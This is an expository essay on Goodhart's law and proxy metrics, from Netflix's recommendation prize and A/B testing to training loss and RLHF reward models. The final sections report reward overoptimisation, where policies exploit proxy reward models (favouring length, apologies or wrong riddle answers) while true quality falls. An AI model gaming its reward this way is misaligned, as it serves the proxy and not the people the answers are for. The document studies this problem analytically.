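In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company, calls this a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. Netflix measured accuracy by the square root of the average squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that a public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set of hidden ratings, while only Netflix knew the errors on the set that would decide the prize, so a team could not win merely by tuning its predictions to the leaderboard.

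After a year, the leading team had reduced the prediction error by 8.43 per cent with a combination of 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix looked at the two best algorithms, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 stars. A simple blend of the two reduced the error to 0.88. Netflix put both into use after engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to respond to new ratings.

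The entry that won the prize two years later blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and found that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The last reductions in error were hard to achieve, possibly because people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

Netflix had also begun to move from posting DVDs to streaming. In the DVD business, a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film at all. With streaming, the company could record what members played, when they watched and which recommendations they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that Netflix learned from these data that there were much better ways to help people find something to watch than focusing on predicting star ratings. Netflix still wanted satisfied customers, but it no longer depended as much on ratings for information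 about them.

The prize gave Netflix two algorithms that were still running in 2013, and Amatriain does not report that greater accuracy made recommendations worse, so some accounts go too far in calling the target useless. Netflix stopped when further gains on the proxy no longer seemed worth the effort.

### Offline scores and live tests

Offline tests score a new algorithm on records of what users did. Those users could choose only from what the old algorithm showed them, so a new one that makes very different recommendations gets little credit for suggesting films that users had no chance to notice. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt relied heavily on offline tests for lack of a better option, but found them less predictive of A/B test results than they wanted.

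Human judgement was not a reliable substitute for A/B testing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of programmes similar to the series *House of Cards*. People often prefer the list that looks more relevant and includes the original British version, but the list that gave more weight to popularity did better in an A/B test.

More powerful models made the mismatch worse. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report that Netflix's neural networks sometimes achieved large offline gains that disappeared in live tests or, in rare cases, turned into losses. They attribute this to powerful models optimizing the wrong objective more accurately than simple models would. The engineers repeatedly revised their offline measures and added some randomness to the recommendations, so that the records would include films the old algorithm would not have shown. Deep learning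 then produced large improvements both offline and online.

An experiment at the German online retailer OTTO measured how offline scores related to purchases. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they gave five random groups of customers different settings of this balance and showed each group about 5.3 million recommendations. Their main offline score was recall, which is how often the item a customer clicked next was among the model's top 20.

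A 1 per cent increase in recall was associated with a 0.9 per cent increase in the share of recommendations that customers clicked and a 0.2 per cent fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Orders per recommendation therefore rose by about 0.7 per cent, so the increase in clicks overstated the benefit of higher recall. The experiment compared five settings of one model, and a different model with the same recall might lead to more or fewer orders.

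The correlation between offline scores and revenue can also be weaker at one stage of a system than at another. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compares an advertising system's early matching stage with a later stage called pre-ranking. Offline scores generally correlated more strongly with revenue at pre-ranking, probably because several models feed the matching stage side by side, so improving one of them changes only part of what the later stages receive.

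### From engagement to retention

Improvements become rarer at each step toward retention. At Netflix, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt saw several changes a year that clearly raised retention, more that raised total viewing without a detectable effect on retention, and even more that only increased use of one part of the product. A better row of recommendations might only draw viewers away from other rows.

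The engineers could also use measures such as viewing to find errors in retention results. When retention rose but viewing did not, they usually suspected chance and ran the test again, and the gain usually did not return. Retention is closer to the goal, but its signal is so weak that a more sensitive proxy can help show whether a result is real.

Waiting for more data rarely reverses a test's result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 A/B tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 versions. It used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its value on day 63, and the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual day-63 results about 95 per cent of the time. However, they identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have adopted based on the 63-day results. High agreement can come largely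 from tests where neither figure shows a clear effect, so it is a weaker guide to how many good changes a company misses.

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who broadly agreed that reversals are rare. The exceptions mostly concerned content quality, pricing, and games that charge players so much that they leave. Facebook, for instance, removed some penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above that of the comparison group after three months.

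The experts' agreement is useful evidence, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public data are scarce. Platforms usually end experiments early if the results are very bad or very good, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. The exceptions also matter more than their number suggests, because each update to an algorithm can lower content quality a little further.

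### Building a proxy and then aiming at it

Google researchers tried to build a better short-run measure from the company's past experiments. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The goal was the number of daily users at the end of a 30-day experiment. Measures that were more sensitive to changes tended to correlate less strongly with that goal. Early daily user numbers correlated most strongly but were the least sensitive.

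The researchers therefore took weighted averages of several measures and searched for *Pareto optimal* weights, meaning weights that no other choice could beat on both sensitivity and correlation. Across more than 500 later experiments, the resulting proxy gave a statistically significant result 8.5 times as often as early daily user numbers did. When the number of users at the end had clearly changed, the proxy detected the change 72 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the early user numbers.

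In those experiments the proxy never pointed clearly in the wrong direction, and in other analyses it did so in less than 1 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence for one link, although 30 days is too short to reveal an effect like the one at Facebook. The experts in Sigerson's workshop thought the early value of the long-run measure itself was often hard to beat, but they mostly judged measures by whether the decisions agreed. The largest advantage of Google's proxy was in detecting effects that the early value was too noisy to show.

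A proxy built from past experiments is reliable only while new changes resemble the old ones. One participant in the workshop described a company that finds a correlation between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the company then sends every user a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise for a reason unrelated to the earlier pattern.

*When Proxy Metrics Break*, by Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes this problem with the company's liked songs. Listeners who like a song probably intend to hear it again, so likes are an early sign of retention. But a team can also get more likes with a bigger button or an animation. Schultzberg recalls changes that raised the proxy by 20 per cent while the long-term measure barely moved. He publishes no data from these experiments, so his account illustrates the failure without establishing how common it is.

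Enlarging the like button can raise the number of likes without improving the long-term outcome they stand for. Schultzberg advises teams to design for the long-term goal and use likes to check the result, and to track several proxies that differ enough that one trick won't raise them all. Google's team refits its proxy every five to six months, which helps if the typical experiment has changed but would not by itself stop a team from enlarging a button.

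### Engagement and what users say they want

Retention and company value do not measure everything users care about. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

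Participants rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. For political tweets, they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, a ranking that increased engagement gave users less of what they said they wanted.

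The study covered a short period, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by participants' answers, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because fewer tweets came from political opponents or attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

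Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes how Facebook brought a survey measure into its ranking in 2018. The company asked thousands of users which interactions they found meaningful, trained a model to predict their answers and used the predictions to rank posts. It used meaningful interactions as a proxy for well-being, based on earlier research into active and passive use of social media. Facebook estimated that related changes to its video service reduced time on the platform by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. It published no evaluation of the effect on users' well-being, so outsiders don't know whether it improved.

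### Fast proxies and occasional checks

Bernhardsson argues that a biased measure can be worth using if it gives results sooner or gives more of them. The three-link chain shows when this is true. Suppose engineers have 1,000 versions but can test only ten for retention. Ten test groups of 2 million members each would take almost a third of the 65 million members Netflix had in 2015. The table gives the expected company value of the version they end up with, first when the errors are unrelated and then in the example with sensational films.

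| How engineers choose | Unrelated errors | Sensational films |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of 1,000 | 1.66 | −1.14 |
| Ten at random, then the best on retention | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Ten most accurate, then the best on retention | 2.3 | 0.5 |

When the errors are unrelated, choosing by accuracy alone beats a retention test of ten random versions. Accuracy has a correlation of only 0.51 with the goal, but it is used to compare many more versions. Using accuracy to draw up a shortlist and retention to choose from it works better than either method alone. With sensational films, adding the retention test turns a harmful choice into a mildly useful one, but picking the shortlist at random would have worked better.

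A company can find out which situation it is in from its past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 earlier A/B tests to estimate how much its long-run measure would have gained under different rules for adopting changes. Netflix replaced its existing proxy because of the results and has since calculated the new one for 257 tests.

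Engineers can also combine the proxy with the measure above it in a single decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging a change by

*a* × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on the goal),

where the goal is something like retention and *a* is between 0 and 1. The best value of *a* rises with the quality of the proxy and falls as the experiment gets larger, because a large enough experiment can measure the goal directly. In simulations, the blend led to better decisions than either measure alone. Chou also shows that a company with a good proxy should run more and smaller experiments, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer and larger ones.

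Small losses can accumulate when no single experiment is large enough to detect them. Suppose a company adopts 50 changes, each of which lowers retention by 0.02 percentage points. By the same calculation as before, detecting one of them would take about 50 million members in each group. If the effects add up, the 50 changes lower retention by one percentage point, and 20,000 members per group would be enough to detect that.

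A *holdback* is a random group of users who keep the old version while everyone else receives the changes. Spotify often leaves 10 per cent of users on the old version for several weeks after an A/B test so that it can measure longer-term retention, such as at six weeks. Google keeps a longer-running group that receives none of the changes approved using its proxy, and Zito and colleagues report that such groups revealed launches with small negative effects. A cumulative holdback cannot by itself identify which of 50 changes caused harm, and if the changes were good, its users go without them for as long as it lasts.

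## Training loss as a stand-in for what a language model can do

Developers of language models want a system that can explain a contract, repair a program or answer a medical question. For most of training, however, they guide the model using its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. This loss is much like the squared error at the bottom of a recommendation system's chain of proxies.

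A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model processes a large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at each point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of these losses over all tokens.

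| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| poured | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| concrete | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 1.46 |

With an average loss of 1.46, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^1.46, or about 4.3, equally likely tokens. This number is its *perplexity*. The loss cannot fall to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. If half of them would continue a sentence with "slab" and half with "wall", the lowest average loss a model can achieve on that word is 0.69, by giving each option a probability of 0.5.

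Developers use this loss because each token in the text serves as a correct answer, so nobody has to label anything, and because calculating it takes almost no computation. It is also differentiable, so a computer can work out how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss. Raising the probability of "poured" from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the loss on that token from 2.30 to 2.21, even if the model's top guess is still wrong. Usefulness has none of these properties, since users judge whole answers, slowly and at some expense, and a verdict of "unhelpful" doesn't identify which of several billion parameters to change.

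### From low loss to useful answers

A model with a low training loss may still not be useful. It may predict its training text well but new text badly, so developers also measure the *validation loss*, which applies the same formula to text kept out of training. Maier and colleagues divide a model's shortfall from the best possible predictor into three errors: training stopped too early, the training text was an imperfect sample, or the model was too small. A model free of all three would predict text as well as possible, but it might still be a poor assistant.

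A model can also have a low average loss without being good at a particular task, because most tokens have nothing to do with that task. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and the probability the model assigns to those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model is now much better at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002, and slightly better prediction of commas could lower it just as much.

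A model may have an ability but not use it as intended. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers (*fine-tuning*) and often on human preferences. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that this later training raised the scores of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent in mathematical reasoning and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent in following instructions. It also greatly reduced the extra information needed to get the model's best performance. The paper concludes that later training makes it easy to get strong performance that pretraining had already made possible. Some of the gain may instead come from practice material for both tests, which the later training included.

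### Overfitting as Goodhart's law

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2022 essay that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. Someone building an image classifier wants it to label new images correctly, but has to train it on other images and minimize a differentiable loss instead of directly maximizing the share of correct labels. With enough training, the loss on the training images can keep falling while the labels on new images get worse, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the strong version of Goodhart's law. He notes that *overfitting* strictly means only that performance on the proxy has become better than performance on the goal, even if performance on the goal hasn't worsened.

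He illustrates this with three models that each learn a curve from the same ten points. A model with 4 parameters is too simple to pass through every point but roughly follows them. One with 10,000 parameters passes through all of them and is smooth in between. One with 10 parameters has just enough parameters to pass through every point, but only by swinging wildly elsewhere. Overfitting is therefore worst when the model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the task.

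Sohl-Dickstein suggests that other fields could borrow the remedies.

| Remedy in machine learning | One of his suggestions elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Collect training examples closer to real use | Rewrite laws and incentives to fit the goal better |
| Penalise large parameters | Charge a small fee for every email |
| Add random noise | Hold school tests at unannounced times |
| Stop when validation loss starts to rise | Suspend trading when share prices become too volatile |
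| Use a smaller model | Limit campaign spending |
| Use a much larger model | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

He warns against applying the last remedy blindly, since making an institution better at pursuing the wrong goal is a terrible idea.

Neth considers early stopping the most effective remedy for severe overfitting, and it is the remedy he recommends for proxies in general. It works well here because validation loss takes little compute and samples the goal directly, using the same formula as the proxy. Few other fields have such a sample. For example, a stock exchange that halts trading when prices become volatile relies on a second proxy.

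Sohl-Dickstein also overstates how general the strong version is. He writes that optimising a proxy very efficiently makes the goal worse, but his own 10,000-parameter model fits its training points perfectly and does well between them. The theorems about resource limits and heavy-tailed errors predict harm only under certain conditions.

### Reading the text once or many times

Overfitting requires a model to see the same examples repeatedly, but large language models often make only one pass over their pretraining data, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. The training loss is then almost a validation loss, because it is measured on passages that are new to the model. Memorising a passage doesn't lower the loss if that passage never appears again. The analogy with overfitting therefore explains little here, and the remaining questions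 are whether a model that predicts text well can do a given task and whether it does so when asked.

Developers increasingly reuse text because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured those returns by comparing repeated text with fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in shorter training runs and about ten in the longest. Some of the repeated runs could be compared with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those ended with a higher validation loss than the single pass.

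Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes over the data and then rose, while training loss kept falling. If the goal is low validation loss, training loss failed as a proxy in the strict sense, because it improved while the goal got worse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) made 100 passes. The model stopped improving within the first 20, and its validation loss then climbed well above that of a single pass.

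Some of the classic remedies help here. Yang and colleagues averaged the predictions of four models and got a loss 0.16 lower than that of a single model twice as wide, using the same amount of computing. Making the model somewhat larger did not prevent overfitting. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is consistent with Sohl-Dickstein's account, because he expects trouble whenever the number of parameters is within a few orders of magnitude of the number of training examples.

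A language model can keep getting better at tasks after its validation loss starts to rise. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving even as its validation loss rose. Validation loss depends on the probability of the correct text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option is most probable. Suppose the right answer has a loss of 2.5 and the wrong one 2.4, so the model picks the wrong one. If further training raises these losses to 3.0 and 3.6, the model gives the right answer a lower probability but now chooses it. Scores on writing code eventually declined, but typically later than one would expect from the validation loss.

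Stopping fine-tuning when validation loss is lowest can work well for some models and badly for others. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models were trained repeatedly on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. Their accuracy improved with more passes even though validation loss rose substantially. The paper found no definite cause, although the models also became more likely to finish their answers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), which used four datasets from customers of the company Baseten, validation loss rose after about two passes, judged answer quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions.

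### Does lower loss bring better performance?

The strongest argument for using loss is that lowering it has improved many abilities at once, such as translation, programming and arithmetic, without a separate objective for each. Training text includes examples of all three, and a model that can carry out a calculation will predict the result better than one that has only learned what results tend to look like.

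In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed nearly the same curve, even when the models differed in size, training settings or basic architecture. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Loss on general text was therefore a good guide for comparing models only when they were trained on the same data.

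Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked at accuracy instead, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that accuracy *Q* depends on the amount of computing *C* roughly as

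−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*,

where *A* and *α* differ between benchmarks. If ten times as much computing halves the left-hand side, for example, accuracy rises from 25 to 50 per cent, and after another tenfold increase to 71 per cent.

This formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the accuracy of larger ones with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss gave an error of 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. This is a reason to forecast accuracy directly, but it doesn't show that lower loss is unhelpful, since loss and accuracy were still closely related in these experiments.

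*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse.

They also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on the web collection C4 looked worse on a test of answering questions in conversation than models trained on another collection, RedPajama, but the C4 models looked better when loss was measured on program code.

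### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tracked loss on correct answers, which can improve long before accuracy does. One of their model families never did better than guessing on a difficult science test, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. That summary goes further than the evidence, because similar loss on correct answers does not guarantee similar accuracy.

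In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how the relationship weakens by measuring how closely a model's result on each question followed the amount of computing used to train it. For the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions in a science test. The share fell to 40 per cent when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options, and it was lower still for plain accuracy. This is because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If training doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises that of a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.05, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

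The choice of tasks also matters. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and, when fitting their formula, left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance. They report that predictions become reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks. Many of the flat or sudden curves in the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues may come from models below such a threshold. Krajewski and colleagues also used only one modern training recipe. When they trained models only on C4, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

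The relationship between loss and task performance can be hard to see among models with similar losses. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models. Among models whose losses vary only a quarter as much, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.32. On a test of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but they did find one in a set with more varied losses. A developer choosing between two good versions of the same model is also comparing similar losses, so loss may not show which version is better at a task, even if it clearly separates a good model from a bad one.

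Models can also have the same loss but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. Among models close to that minimum, larger ones did better on other tasks than smaller ones, and further training improved performance without lowering the loss. Language models trained on real text were too far from the minimum to test in the same way. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a case from ordinary pretraining in which a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on tasks.

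### Lower loss, worse results after fine-tuning

Most people use language models that developers have fine-tuned after pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, starting from versions saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions and about 2 per cent lower on general tests, roughly the same as a version trained on only 1.5 trillion.

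To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged it. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the gains from more pretraining.

They saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still decline with more training, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one.

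Part of the cause appears to be that developers usually reduce the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining to lower the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this makes small changes to the model's parameters more damaging, so the model forgets more during fine-tuning.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a learning rate held constant after warm-up with the best schedule that reduced it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a validation loss 0.127 higher after pretraining, but an average score 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. With 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 higher and the score only 0.3 points higher.

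Han and colleagues found a similar conflict with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. In a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same value was best for both.

These effects are small compared with the overall gains from pretraining, but large enough to change which of several good models a developer should choose. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a developer can use loss to draw up a shortlist, as recommendation engineers do with prediction error, and choose between the models after fine-tuning them. The shortlist has to include models with higher loss, because in the experiments by Yano and colleagues the model with the highest pretraining loss did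 best after fine-tuning.

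## Reward models as a stand-in for human judgement

Developers want a pretrained language model to write the answers people find most useful, but training requires scores for far more answers than human raters could read. They therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use it to score any number of answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of this method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

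The method creates another chain of proxies. The reward model's score stands for the raters' choices, the choices stand for the qualities in the developer's guidelines, and those qualities stand for what users need.

### From guidelines to a trained model

The developer first writes guidelines for the raters, usually asking for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters may share values but disagree about what these words mean. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many developers leave the criteria vague, especially for expert raters, and expect the reward model to infer them from the raters' choices. If a user asks how soon a car can park on a new concrete drive, a guideline to be helpful doesn't settle whether "after about a week" is better than a page about curing and weather.

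A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. This records which answer the rater preferred, but not why or by how much. Raters with no preference may have to choose anyway, and those short of time may judge by superficial features. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, lists known biases towards longer answers, certain formatting and strong openings. Many of these biases are common in human judgement, so they are hard to remove while collecting the data.

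Next, the developer fits the reward model to the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 73 per cent. Training uses the same −ln *p* loss as pretraining, but *p* is now the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

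A single score hides disagreement among raters. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the short answer about the drive and 40 per cent prefer the long one, the best fit puts the short answer ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The scores would be the same whether every rater was slightly unsure or two groups of users wanted different things. The reward model can also learn a shortcut. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that scores correlated strongly with length, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

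Finally, the developer trains the language model, which researchers call the *policy*, to write answers that score well. Training maximises

(average score) − *λ* × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in 20 and the policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0. Developers penalise drift because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and may misjudge very different ones. Unless they collect new choices during training, no rater sees the answers the policy has learned to write.

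### The gold reward model

Measuring human opinion throughout training would take a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

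They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues measured the distance *d* from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is

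ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so picking the best of 16 answers gives a distance of 1.35, and the best of 1,000 gives 2.43.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method, with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the proxy. On their scale, the starting model's average gold score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is *a* − 2*bd* for best-of-n and *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b* for reinforcement learning. The last three rows of the table use illustrative values, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.16 for best-of-n and *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

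| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | *d*(*a* − *bd*) | *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) |
| Distance at the peak | *a*/(2*b*) | e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | *a*²/(4*b*) | *b* × e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | *a*/*b* | e^(*a*/*b*) |
| Example: distance at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| Example: gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Example: distance where the gain is gone | 5 | 12.2 |

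In the best-of-n example, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers per question. It is already 0.79 for the best of 16 and is still 0.93 for the best of 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so going past the peak wastes computing more than it harms the answers.

Reinforcement learning can go much further past its peak. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance, which is its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve, a developer who trained 2.7 times as long as needed to reach the peak would lose the entire gain.

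Larger reward models had a lower *b*. In reinforcement learning *a* stayed almost constant, so the peak was higher and occurred at a greater distance. If *b* in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.18, the peak moves from a distance of 4.48 to 5.92, and the gold score there rises from 0.90 to 1.07.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

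Gold scores improved with more comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but not once the policy writes answers far longer than those in the data.

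They also calculated the effect of collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model partway through. If a run of total distance *d* has *k* equal stages, and *a* and *b* stay the same in each, the final gold score rises by *b* × *d* × ln *k*. In the example, four stages would add 1.24 to the peak score of 0.90. They did not test this, and expected the formula to fail if the stages were too short.

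### The gold model is a proxy too

Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Answer the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

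The proxy scored "tornado" far above "sponge", the riddle's usual answer, and the gold model corrected that mistake. But the gold model also scored "pothole" above "sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold labels. It leaves out the gap between those labels and what people want, so total overoptimisation in a real system could be worse than their curves suggest.

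The same pattern appears in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged the outputs. This makes it less likely that the decline came from one training method, although GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for human judgement.

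Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should drift for a given amount of data. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

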